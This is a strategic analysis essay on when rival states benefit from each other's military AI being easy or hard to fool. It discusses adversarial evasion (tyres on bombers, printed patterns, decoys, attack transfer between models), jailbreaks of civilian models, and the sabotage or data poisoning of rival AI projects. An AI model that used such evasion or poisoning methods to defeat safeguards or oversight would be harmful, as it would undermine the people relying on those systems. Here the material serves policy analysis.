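Fooling a rival's AI is worthwhile only if the rival uses it for something important. The US military's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. About half of the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff therefore use it. Their uses range from office chores to military planning, so we can't tell from the number of users how many would be in trouble if it failed.

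Hegseth wants the dependence to deepen quickly. In the Department of War memorandum, he told officials to regard moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue the objectives their makers intend. A well-aligned model can still be easy to fool, so Hegseth didn't explicitly say he would tolerate poor robustness. But his list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation, and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, presumably including some of the tests that would reveal adversarial weaknesses.

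Hegseth also ordered that the newest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, so testers will have little time to look for weaknesses. But an opponent who spends six months preparing an attack may find that the Americans have since replaced the model. Whether the attack still works depends on how well it transfers to the new version.

Militaries have adopted AI unevenly. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, reports that US intelligence and defence organisations still rely mostly on people to analyse imagery, despite six decades of attempts to automate the work. An enemy who fooled American image classifiers into missing a missile launcher would often still have to hide it from human analysts.

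Less is public about China. CNAS says the PLA is looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems, and Qi writes that both countries have already integrated AI widely into weapons and support platforms. Neither source gives figures, so outsiders can't say how much the PLA would lose if its AI failed in a war.

### Tyres on the bombers

The best-known battlefield example comes from Russia's war in Ukraine. In late August 2023 a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across its wings and fuselage. The base is about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, and long-range drones had attacked it several times. Tyres soon appeared on Tu-160 bombers and a Su-34 strike aircraft. By October 2024 the Russians were laying up to 20 tyres on each wing of the bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, according to DroneXL (2024).

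The War Zone argued that the tyres were more likely meant to confuse *image-matching seekers* than to protect against small explosives, which was how some observers had explained them. An image-matching seeker compares images taken in the last part of a missile's flight with stored images of the target. It doesn't depend on radio signals, so ordinary jamming doesn't affect it, but a layer of rubber can break up the target's outline and heat pattern. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles with infrared imaging seekers, and was starting to use its own Neptune missile, reportedly with a similar seeker, against targets on land. The Russians also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, which would make little sense as protection against blast.

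This is good circumstantial evidence, but Russia has never explained the tyres, as SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes. The American confirmation that people often cite is also weaker than it sounds. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, was speaking about software updates at the event transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). Her "classic unclassified example" was that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when somebody puts tyres on its wings. She didn't mention Russia or say that the trick had saved an aircraft.

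Nobody outside the two militaries seems to know whether the tyres on Russia's bombers have worked. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* called their effect "unknown" when the first clear pictures appeared. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia and sent up to 117 of them against five air bases, including Olenya. Military Wiki's *Operation Spiderweb* says the Ukrainians had trained their targeting software on old bombers in a museum. The Insider estimates that the attack put 12 to 14 strategic bombers out of service, at least for a time. The tyres evidently didn't make the fleet safe, but the drones carried cameras that let a pilot see the target, and a disguise that confuses a missile's seeker may not fool a person who knows what a bomber with tyres on it looks like.

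The case is also only partly about AI, since some image-matching seekers use methods much older than modern machine learning. Moore's point applies to seekers of both kinds. If developers need six months to teach a model about tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. She complained that developers updated some models perhaps twice a year, while her host, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics in Ukraine change every week. At those rates, an opponent could use old tyres to keep an expensive system wrong for most of a war.

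### When both sides have the same weakness

If American and Chinese engineers build similar models from similar data, an attack on one side's AI may also work on the other's. Each government might then see the rival's weakness as a warning about its own systems rather than an advantage.

The technical part of this objection is sound. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier reduced its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had collected different training data and guessed the network's design wrongly still reduced it to 18%. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy fell to 20%. The researchers altered tiny pictures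 digitally, so fielded systems might do much better. But if attacks carry over this well between models with different data and designs, keeping those details secret may not protect either military very much.

Some military AI is even built on the same family of models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to the PLA had built a military question-answering system on an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. A few days later, Meta announced that US defence agencies and contractors could use Llama too. The Chinese researchers didn't say whether their system had entered service. Further training may also remove some of a model's original weaknesses.

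But a shared weakness hurts A only if B learns of the attack and can use it before A has fixed its own systems. With the earlier numbers for target recognition, an attack that lowers B's robustness by $d$ is worth $(5 - 0.5)d = 4.5d$ to A. Suppose that B copies it and lowers A's robustness by a fraction $t$ of that amount. A then loses $(5 + 1)td = 6td$, so the attack is still worth having if

$$4.5d > 6td, \qquad \text{that is, if } t < 0.75$$

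The fraction $t$ depends on both transferability and how many of its own systems A has repaired. If the attack works on A's models 84% as well as on B's, but A has repaired half of its systems before using the attack, $t$ is 0.42. A can start repairs as soon as it finds the attack, whereas B may first see it in battle. But the repairs may not last, as KataGo's developers found.

Using widely available models also makes a military's AI easier for its enemy to attack, which strengthens the premise. An American unit that receives a commercial model within 30 days of its release will be using something close to what any customer can query, so Chinese researchers could practise attacks through an ordinary account. If the PLA builds on Chinese open-weight models, American researchers can download the parameters and use them to design attacks with full access to the underlying model. Each side would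 have an easily accessible practice target and an incentive to find a weakness before the other side finds it.

### A weakness that works when it matters

Zhang and colleagues are the main source for a more practical doubt, that most attacks from the research literature would fail in the field. They fixed printed patterns to a Jeep and drove it around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three models that would analyse the video. The patterns had cut detection almost to zero in digital tests, but in the real footage they only sometimes confused the models at low altitude. They stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make them out. The researchers estimated that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to fool high-flying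 surveillance.

They argued that even a disguise that worked 99% of the time wouldn't hide a moving vehicle for long, because at 30 frames per second the software would still spot it in one frame out of a hundred, or about once every 3.3 seconds. This seems to assume that every frame is a fresh chance to detect the Jeep. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a disguise that works in one will probably work in the next, and the software could go much longer between detections.

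Other sensors are a further obstacle, since a printed pattern doesn't affect radar. Small metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a radar model's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back to 56%. Combining several sensors should help, though the researchers warned against relying on a simple majority vote. They pointed to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three types of sensor failed to identify her correctly.

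A commander also has to decide whether to stake anything on a trick that may fail. Suppose it works with probability $p$, brings a gain $G$ if it does and costs $L$ if it doesn't. Relying on it makes sense only if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Moving a convoy in daylight might save a day ($G = 1$) but risk the whole convoy ($L = 9$), so the disguise would have to work more than 90% of the time to justify the move. If tyres on a parked bomber fail to disguise it, almost nothing is lost ($L$ is close to zero), so the Russians had reason to try them even if they doubted the tyres would work. A weakness that attackers can't count on will therefore change fewer plans than its success rate in a laboratory suggests, but they may still use it freely where they would lose little if it failed.

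The RAND results count mainly against mathematically designed attacks. The researchers found that other methods of fooling the same systems are often cheaper and more effective. In their audio tests, software that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on normal recordings. A sophisticated attack reduced that to 70%, added static to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate to 32%. A state that wants its rival's AI to fail would benefit from a crude method as much as from a clever one. The study also covered only hiding and left decoys for later work, although decoys are prominent in what the PLA has practised. If an attacker can get into the enemy's networks, ordinary hacking of the computers around a model is often more practical than fooling the model itself, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025).

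How long a weakness lasts may matter more than how dramatic it is. Zhang and colleagues compare AI with radar and radio in the Second World War, when each side repeatedly defeated the other's devices and the advantage went to whoever noticed and replaced a beaten system sooner. They thought engineers could develop a fix within days or weeks of detecting an attack and send out new software within hours. The time needed to detect an attack is unpredictable, because a drone that misses a disguised truck gives no sign of its mistake. Moore's remarks two years later suggest that real updates took far longer than they had assumed. If the US military does learn to replace its models every month, each Chinese discovery will be worth less, but Chinese researchers will have more reason to keep looking for new ones.

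### AI that never reaches the battlefield

A government that knows its AI is brittle may not use it in combat. Its rival would then never see the failure it had hoped for, but would still gain because the other side would fight more slowly, with people doing work meant for machines.

Suppose that a working AI system is worth 10 to B, compared with relying on people alone, and that being fooled costs B 20. If A can fool the system half the time, using it is worth

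$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 20 = -5$$

and B should leave it at home. Without the weakness B would have had 10, so A has deprived it of 10 without attacking anything. If B doesn't know about the weakness and takes the system to war, A deprives it of 15 on average. With these invented numbers, two thirds of the benefit doesn't depend on surprise. B should use the system if A can fool it less than a third of the time, and the benefit to A then comes from the occasional failure in battle.

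In practice the choice is less stark, because a military can use AI and tell its people to distrust it. Singer and Graham report that PLA Daily warned commanders in April 2025 against depending on technology, and that Chinese writers want war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice from a machine. Such checks limit the damage from deception, but they take time, and much of the reason to use AI is to save time. CNAS expects that as models improve, trust will replace capability as the main limit on military AI.

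An attacker can also try to make a rival distrust its own AI. In the RAND scenario, people check every detection before anyone acts on it. Zhang and colleagues note that an enemy could use decoys to flood these people with false alarms until they had to ignore the AI altogether, even though the model might still be working well by its usual measures.

The objection assumes that governments hold back AI they have reason to doubt. Hegseth's memorandum suggests otherwise, since he regards delay as the greater danger and wants units to learn by using AI in the field. A military that takes this approach is more likely to discover its AI's weaknesses in combat. For a rival hoping to exploit them, that is better than facing a cautious opponent that keeps the system in the laboratory. Deterring the Americans from using a system is harder, because a convincing demonstration of its weakness would also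 help them fix it.

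## When a state is safer if its rival's AI is hard to fool

A state that fools its rival's missile-warning system could provoke an attack on itself, because the rival may fire before it learns that the missiles on its screens don't exist. This is the clearest case in which the harm a state suffers from its rival's failures outweighs the military advantage of causing them. A state may also want its rival's intelligence software, civilian AI models and financial systems to withstand attack, though usually for weaker reasons. Both sides may be safer if a few other systems, such as AI that searches for hidden missiles, stay easy to fool.

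### How a false alarm could start a war

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that accidents don't cause wars by themselves, since somebody still has to decide to attack. A government that sees signs of an attack has to compare two losses. $L_1$ is what it would lose in a war that it starts at once, and $L_2$ is the larger amount it would lose if it waited and the attack turned out to be real. Let $p$ be the probability that the attack is real, and suppose that waiting costs nothing if the alarm is false. Striking at once then looks better if

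$$L_1 < pL_2, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{L_1}{L_2}$$

If the losses are 60 and 100, the government will strike once it is more than 60% sure. Schelling, who made the argument in words, wanted both sides to have missiles that could survive a surprise attack. A government with such missiles loses little by waiting, so $L_2$ is close to $L_1$. It can therefore hold back until it is almost certain. Its rival knows this, so it has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can be calmer too.

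How much an alarm raises $p$ depends on what leaders already believe. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on any day. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is perhaps one in 100,000, an alarm is about 99% likely to be false. In a crisis, when leaders put the chance of an attack at 5%, they should conclude that the same alarm is about 98% likely to be real. A false alarm is therefore far more dangerous in a crisis, even if the equipment works just as well.

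A is unlikely to set off B's alarm on purpose, but it might do so while trying to do something else. In a conventional war, A might feed false tracks to B's radars to make B waste interceptors, and B might also use those radars to watch for nuclear missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that a state may read an attack on its sensors or command posts as an attempt to disable its nuclear forces, even if the attacker's aims are purely conventional.

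Silencing B's alarm could be dangerous too. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Ryabikhin (2019) reports that experts were discussing whether to use nuclear weapons to deter a massive cyberattack on command and warning systems, since such an attack might be the first step in a nuclear strike. He saw many reasons not to, including the difficulty of identifying the attacker. If B's warning system misses real missiles, that helps a rival only if the rival intends to strike first. And if B suspects the weakness, it has more reason to fire early.

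### Past false alarms

In November 1979, somebody at the Cheyenne Mountain command centre in Colorado mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared to launch. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), American leaders discovered the mistake only when they looked at the raw data from their warning satellites, a second source of information that the tape hadn't affected. A skilled intruder might cause the same kind of false alarm on purpose.

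In September 1983, a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and did not report it as an attack. Ryabikhin writes that the system's designers had planned to include a visual channel alongside the automatic one, so that operators could assess the situation themselves, but later removed it. They argued that leading specialists had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be emotional. That may be a good argument about average performance, but it is weaker against an opponent, because anyone who learns to fool the algorithm doesn't also have to fool an independent human observer.

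Andrew Fishberg, in a paper collected in Ahmed, Badu and colleagues' *On the Horizon* (2025), argues that AI in nuclear command needs guarantees about its worst-case behaviour, and that researchers are beginning to provide them for some kinds of AI. But as with adversarial training, a guarantee covers only the changes that somebody thought to specify, and the Soviet designers evidently hadn't allowed for that reflection.

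### Two joint warning centres, one of which never opened

Steinbruner, in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, explains why the United States had an interest in better Russian sensors. Each country kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes, so each had to trust that the other wouldn't respond to a false alarm. American satellites and radars could detect a large attack reliably. Russia's system, inherited from the Soviet Union, had gaps in its coverage, which made Russia more likely to attack the United States by mistake.

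In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share information on missile launches. The first result was a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, where 18 Russian officers worked with Americans from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000. Officials worried that older computers would read the year 2000 as 1900 and that Russia's warning system might produce false data. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes crews of three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators, with a secure telephone line to Moscow. For each launch they could share seven facts:

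- the time of liftoff
- the starting point
- the direction
- the time of impact
- the place of impact
- the type of booster
- whether there was one missile or several

Before New Year the crews detected three Scud missiles that Russia had fired at Chechnya. The change of date caused no serious trouble, so nobody found out how well the centre would have worked in an emergency.

The Americans supplied processed data but withheld the raw data. Russia supplied no electronic data. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* reports that, according to an American defence official, the Russians didn't want to reveal the strengths and weaknesses of their system. This arrangement resembles the cell in the missile-warning table where A shares and B withholds. The United States gave Russia something useful and got little back except a smaller chance of being attacked by mistake.

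Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2000 to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. It would have reported both countries' launches and, by its third phase, those of other countries too, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)*. It never opened. Fox News reported in 2001 that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction, and that American officials feared setting a precedent. The new Bush administration, which was keener on missile defence and less inclined to work with Russia, also put the agreement under review.

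Steinbruner thought the design had a deeper flaw. To protect its sensors from scrutiny, each side would filter its data before sharing it. The reports would show whether a launch involved one object or several, but commanders would want to know exactly how many missiles were coming and where they would land. He feared such limited reports might create suspicion instead of reassurance. At the event Fox News covered, Geoffrey Forden of MIT argued that Moscow wouldn't rely on American information in a crisis anyway, and that Washington should help Russia repair its own warning system.

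Forden's objection is strong. The United States controls the data it provides, and in a crisis Russia would worry most about an American attack, so it would be foolish for Russia to rely on that data to judge whether an attack was under way. Better Russian sensors wouldn't have this problem, but American engineers who helped repair them would learn their weaknesses. The two countries explored a compromise, to jointly build two satellites that would watch launches from different angles, but Steinbruner notes that neither government had connected the proposal to the Moscow centre.

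The United States and the Soviet Union opened the nuclear risk reduction centres they agreed to set up in 1987. The centres carry messages such as treaty notifications, which reveal nothing about how either side's sensors work. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe how the State Department used the channel on 11 September 2001, when the Pentagon's own link was down, to tell Russia that American forces had gone on higher alert and that "This is not directed at Russia". In 1995, Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry in advance about the launch of a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers running the warning system, and Yeltsin put his nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov admit there is little public evidence on whether the centres have prevented an accidental war.

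Nobody knows how many AI systems this exception covers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are spending billions on AI without building it into nuclear decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. But a leader who keeps sole authority to launch still depends on what sensors and analysts report. *Converging Risks* says there are few, if any, real cases of AI supporting decisions in nuclear or near-nuclear crises, so the evidence that robustness matters there comes from older technology.

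### When a third party forges the evidence

A *catalytic war* is a war that a third party provokes between two states. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction without being used up. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) is a journal article on the subject. No such nuclear war has happened.

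Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that AI makes catalytic nuclear war more plausible, because even a third party without nuclear weapons could manipulate what nuclear powers believe. In one of its fictional scenarios, a state hires hackers to make a fake video of a second state's commanders planning an attack on a third. The hackers slip the video into the third state's AI-assisted intelligence system, and that state strikes first. The article also describes a "double-sided" version, in which the third party attacks both rivals and makes each believe the other did it.

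Both rivals want such an attack to fail, even if each would like to fool the other's software itself.

People can fall for forgeries without help from AI. In 2016, after a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that his country had them too. Israel denied the story, and the exchange did not escalate. Starting a war this way would probably take a much better forgery, at a moment when the two governments already expected the worst of each other. The Modern War Institute article concedes that attacks on warning satellites and radars are probably beyond less sophisticated groups, although it predicts that AI will make them easier.

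Rivals may also disagree about how much third parties matter. In the early 1980s, American officials and senators worried about nuclear terrorism and about third parties drawing the superpowers into a war, while Soviet leaders worried mainly about the United States. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted the risk reduction centres to keep the two governments in close contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism. The centres that opened had a narrower job, partly because Soviet negotiators insisted on it.

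Protection against a third party is easier to share if it doesn't also protect B against A. The National Academies' *Additional Future Possibilities for Cooperation* describes how American and Russian experts considered a jointly run radar to track missiles from Iran. The radar could have sat on a platform in the Caspian or Black Sea and pointed south, so that it wouldn't help either country stop the other's retaliatory strike. Even so, the experts judged the idea premature because the two governments didn't trust each other enough. This separation is harder with AI, because engineers would struggle to build a detector that catches a terrorist's fake videos but misses the CIA's.

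Sharing samples of forgeries that criminals and terrorists have already used might be safer than sharing a general method for detecting them. The samples would help B against those groups and reveal little about A's own techniques. But B could still be fooled by the first forgery of a new kind, which might have serious consequences.

### Civilian models and shared infrastructure

Developers train AI models to refuse requests for help with building weapons or breaking into computers. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to help anyway, so resistance to jailbreaks is a form of adversarial robustness. If criminals jailbreak a Chinese model to help them write malicious software, the victims could be in Shanghai or Chicago. The United States and China therefore each benefit when the other's safeguards work.

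In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) shortlist weapons-related misuse, cyber threats and reliability failures as risks the two countries could discuss in their proposed talks. They recommend a modest exchange of technical good practice and would keep export controls and access to American models out of the talks.

This case is less clear than missile warning, because militaries use commercial models too. A training method that makes a model harder to jailbreak might also make a military agent harder for an enemy to manipulate. Sharing a filter that recognises questions about dangerous pathogens would carry much less risk, since the filter would not help a drone find tanks.

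Robustness also helps only when developers control how people use their models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it until it no longer refuses. A government that fears misuse of its rival's open-weight models may therefore care more about which models the rival's companies release than about how well they train those models to refuse. It may care even less about that training if the misuse would mainly harm the rival. Each government has reason to stop a pandemic that could spread everywhere, but might not care about fraud that hurts only the other's banks.

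In peacetime, each government also has good reason to want the AI in shared infrastructure to be robust, even when the other country runs it. Its interest is roughly proportional to how much of the damage from a failure would cross the border. Suppose Chinese banks use AI to approve payments, and criminals learn to make it reject valid ones. American banks and companies waiting for the money would lose too. If one country's airlines and air traffic controllers use AI that attackers can trick into misjudging an aircraft's position, the passengers at risk will include the other country's citizens.

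A state's preferences might change in a war. *Converging Risks* notes that military AI depends on commercial cloud services, power grids and communications networks, and that a cyberattack on a grid could cut off AI-assisted surveillance. A military planner may therefore want some of the rival's civilian systems to be vulnerable, while the same government's finance ministry wants them secure. This conflict is probably smallest for international payments and civil aviation, where an attack would do a lot of damage at home, and largest for a power grid that serves only the rival.

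### AI that looks for hidden missiles

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines strategic stability as a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to use nuclear weapons during a conflict. Stability depends on *secure retaliation*, each side's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Submarines provide it by hiding in the ocean, and mobile launchers by moving around on land. Schelling saw that each side gains when the other's retaliatory forces are safe, and he developed his ideas about this kind of cooperation with Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961).

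An AI system that could reliably find hidden missiles would undermine this. If A's software tracks B's launchers, B has to worry that A will destroy them in a surprise attack. B then has more to lose by waiting, so $L_2$ rises and B will strike on weaker evidence. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, said on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) that the faster pace of AI-assisted conflict is particularly risky for states whose ability to retaliate is already shaky.

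B therefore wants A's tracking software to be easy to fool. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson's *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* (2019) and Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) consider how states might protect their forces by deceiving such systems. B could use decoy launchers, false radio traffic or camouflage, and it wouldn't need to hide every launcher. Suppose it has 100 launchers and A finds each with 90% probability, independently of the others. A's chance of finding all 100 is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000, and it would miss ten on average. Even at 99% per launcher, A would find them all only about 37% of the time. But the errors wouldn't be independent, since an improvement that let A see through one camouflage net might let it see through all of them.

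More surprisingly, A may also be safer if its own tracker is brittle. In the earlier model, each unit of A's own robustness was worth $qV + c$. Let $D$ be the damage from a nuclear attack on A, and let $e$ be the increase in the chance of such an attack as A's tracker goes from useless to perfect and B becomes more fearful. A is better off with a useless tracker if

$$eD > qV + c$$

If $qV$ is 50, $c$ is 1 and $D$ is 1,000, this holds once $e$ is above 5.1 percentage points. A government might reject the conclusion because a good tracker would let it destroy many of B's missiles if war came anyway. That benefit should be counted in $qV$, and if it is large enough, A should want the tracker.

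What each side knows also matters. If A's tracker is brittle but A believes it works, A may attack expecting to destroy all of B's missiles, then suffer retaliation from those it missed. B may still fire early if it believes the brittle tracker works. The weakness makes both sides calmer only if both know about it, and once A's engineers know, they will want to fix it.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the closest precedent for an agreement to stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, which left each able to retaliate against the other. The large radars that missile defence needed were visible to satellites, but A could improve its tracking software overnight without B noticing. Limits on the number or type of sensors would be easier to check than a promise to leave the software easy to fool.

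### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang went further, proposing that vulnerability could deter states from trying to dominate the world with AI, an idea they called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise it as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence in which rivals respond to an aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They might hack the project or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage any such attempt.

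This works only if each side's most advanced projects remain open to attack. Most of the sabotage would target computers, power supplies or people, which has little to do with adversarial robustness, but poisoning a rival's training data would attack the model itself. If both sides learned to prevent poisoning, they would lose one of the less violent ways to stop each other.

The states would first have to notice a bid for dominance. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements and that AI has no equivalent. Fishberg, writing about AI arms control in general, says that algorithms leave no radioactive traces and that data centres are neither obviously military nor easy to monitor. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether it is training a model to run factories or to win a war. A state might therefore sabotage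 a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

The damage might not last either. Fishberg notes that people can copy software instantly, so a project that kept a backup of its model could resume work once it had access to other computers. The saboteur would have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk retaliation. A project left open to a rival's saboteurs may also be open to criminals who want to steal the model.

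The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails on timing. A state with secure nuclear forces can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. That recreates the pressure to strike early that Schelling wanted to remove. Supporters could answer that the threat of sabotage might work without anyone carrying it out, as nuclear threats have. But the threat is less believable if nobody can agree on what would trigger it, and each government will keep trying to protect its own AI projects.

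### What A wants, by type of system

The table assumes that A does not plan a nuclear first strike.

| Type of system in B's hands | What A wants | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | Brittle against A's disguises and jamming | A gains in battle when B's weapons miss |
| Missile warning | Robust | A false alarm could lead B to attack A |
| Intelligence analysis in a crisis | Robust against third parties' forgeries, perhaps not against A's | A forgery could provoke a war, but A may want to deceive B itself |
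| Safeguards on civilian models | Robust, if the method has little military use | Criminals and terrorists could use B's models against A |
| International finance and aviation | Robust, at least in peacetime | Losses and accidents would hurt A's citizens too |
| Domestic power grid | Mixed | Failures may spread to A, but A may want to disrupt the grid in a war |
| AI that tracks A's hidden missiles | Brittle, with B aware of it | A keeps its ability to retaliate, and B isn't tempted to strike first |
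| A project that aims at AI dominance | Open to sabotage, on the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction | A can stop B from gaining a decisive lead |

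## Why robustness knowledge would be kept secret, and what earlier rivals did

If A wants B's target recogniser to stay brittle, A has a reason not to explain how to harden one. The second premise of the argument is that rivals will hide whatever knowledge they compete over, which is too broad a generalisation from this case. Armies also compete over the fitness of their soldiers, yet the US Army publishes its fitness manuals. Secrecy helps only if the rival could use the information and doesn't already have it, and it often has drawbacks for the side that keeps the secret.

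### Methods, attacks and test results

Knowledge about robustness can be divided into general methods, specific attacks on known systems, and the settings and test results of a state's own systems.

General methods for hardening a model, such as adversarial training, work for many uses. If A publishes a good one, B can apply it to its drones. In the target-recognition example, A lost 0.45 when this raised B's robustness by 0.1. But if B already knows the method or will soon find it, A gains little by keeping it secret. Secrecy also keeps the method from A's allies, from the banks and software companies A wants to protect, and from most of the people who might notice if it doesn't work.

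An attack might be a printed panel that makes a particular model label trucks as tractors. If the model belongs to B, A may lose the attack by revealing the panel, because B can retrain. Publishing a panel that fools A's own model gives B a weapon until A finds a repair. Because attacks transfer between models, the same panel may carry both risks. An intelligence officer who discovered it while studying Chinese drones would want to keep it secret, but the engineers who maintain American drones would need to know about it.

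Settings and test results include the confidence threshold at which a drone's software reports a truck, which sensor it relies on when two disagree, and how many attacks succeeded in last year's trials. B would learn from this information where to aim its attacks, but couldn't do much with it to improve its own models. In the earlier model, A loses 0.6 from a leak that lowers its robustness by 0.1, more than it loses by giving B a method worth 0.1.

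Secrecy has drawbacks even here. An officer who hasn't heard that a recogniser missed 30% of disguised trucks in tests may trust it too much. B may also underestimate a robust system and start a fight it would otherwise have avoided.

### When states hide a capability

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) start from the danger that a rival will underestimate what it can't see, and ask when states show each other their secret military capabilities. They focus on capabilities that exploit a weakness the other side could fix if it learned of it. An attack on a flaw in the enemy's software may stop working altogether once the enemy knows about it, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has seen it. An input that fools B's target recogniser is like the software attack in this respect.

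Their rule depends on how unique the capability is, meaning whether its owner has other ways to do the same job, and on how easily the rival could fix the weakness. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast episode, Long explains that a state should hide a unique capability if the rival can easily counter it. It can safely show one of several similar capabilities if the rival would need a long time to respond. The other two combinations are harder to judge.

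*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes one American capability that was kept secret and another that was revealed. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Americans kept quiet about it because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying about it. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the Americans had other sources of intelligence and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it expensive to change their procedures.

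The right choice between hiding and revealing a capability can change over time. In the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines, which gave it a unique warning of Soviet preparations for war. It hid this ability until a spy ring led by John Walker revealed it to Moscow. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and moved their submarines closer to home, and the Americans had to work hard to regain some of what they had lost. By the 1980s the Americans were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, so US admirals spoke to Congress much more openly about their tracking. They hoped to persuade Moscow that it couldn't win that competition.

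Long thinks revelations are most useful in peacetime competition of this kind. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, a revelation may persuade the rival to back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later.

By this rule, A should hide a weakness in B's AI that B can remove by retraining one model, especially if A has no other way to fool that model. A weakness that survives repeated attempts to train it away, as the ring of stones in Go did, is a better candidate for a demonstration. A might show B that B's drones are easy to fool, hoping that B would rely on them less or give up a plan that depended on them.

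A could also show that a capability works while hiding how. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the Pentagon let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked but fed them misleading technical details. Holmes (2020), reviewing their theory in *Article Review 145*, likewise argues that a state can advertise what a weapon does without revealing how it does it. This would often be harder with an evasion attack. If A demonstrated one by driving a disguised truck past B's drone, B could train its model on the video.

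A robust system, on the other hand, is more like the tank, since it still works after B learns that it is hard to fool. A may therefore want to advertise its robustness while hiding the details of its tests. B would have to decide whether to believe this. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a partial disclosure can provoke a rival into spending money on countermeasures to something it only half understands, so B would have reason to be suspicious.

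The two variables don't capture the danger that B will copy A's attack and use it against A. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the spread of technology as a risk in *Correspondence*, an exchange about the theory. In the Second World War, the danger of copying kept a cheap and effective attack on radar out of use for more than a year.

### The foil strips that neither side dared to drop

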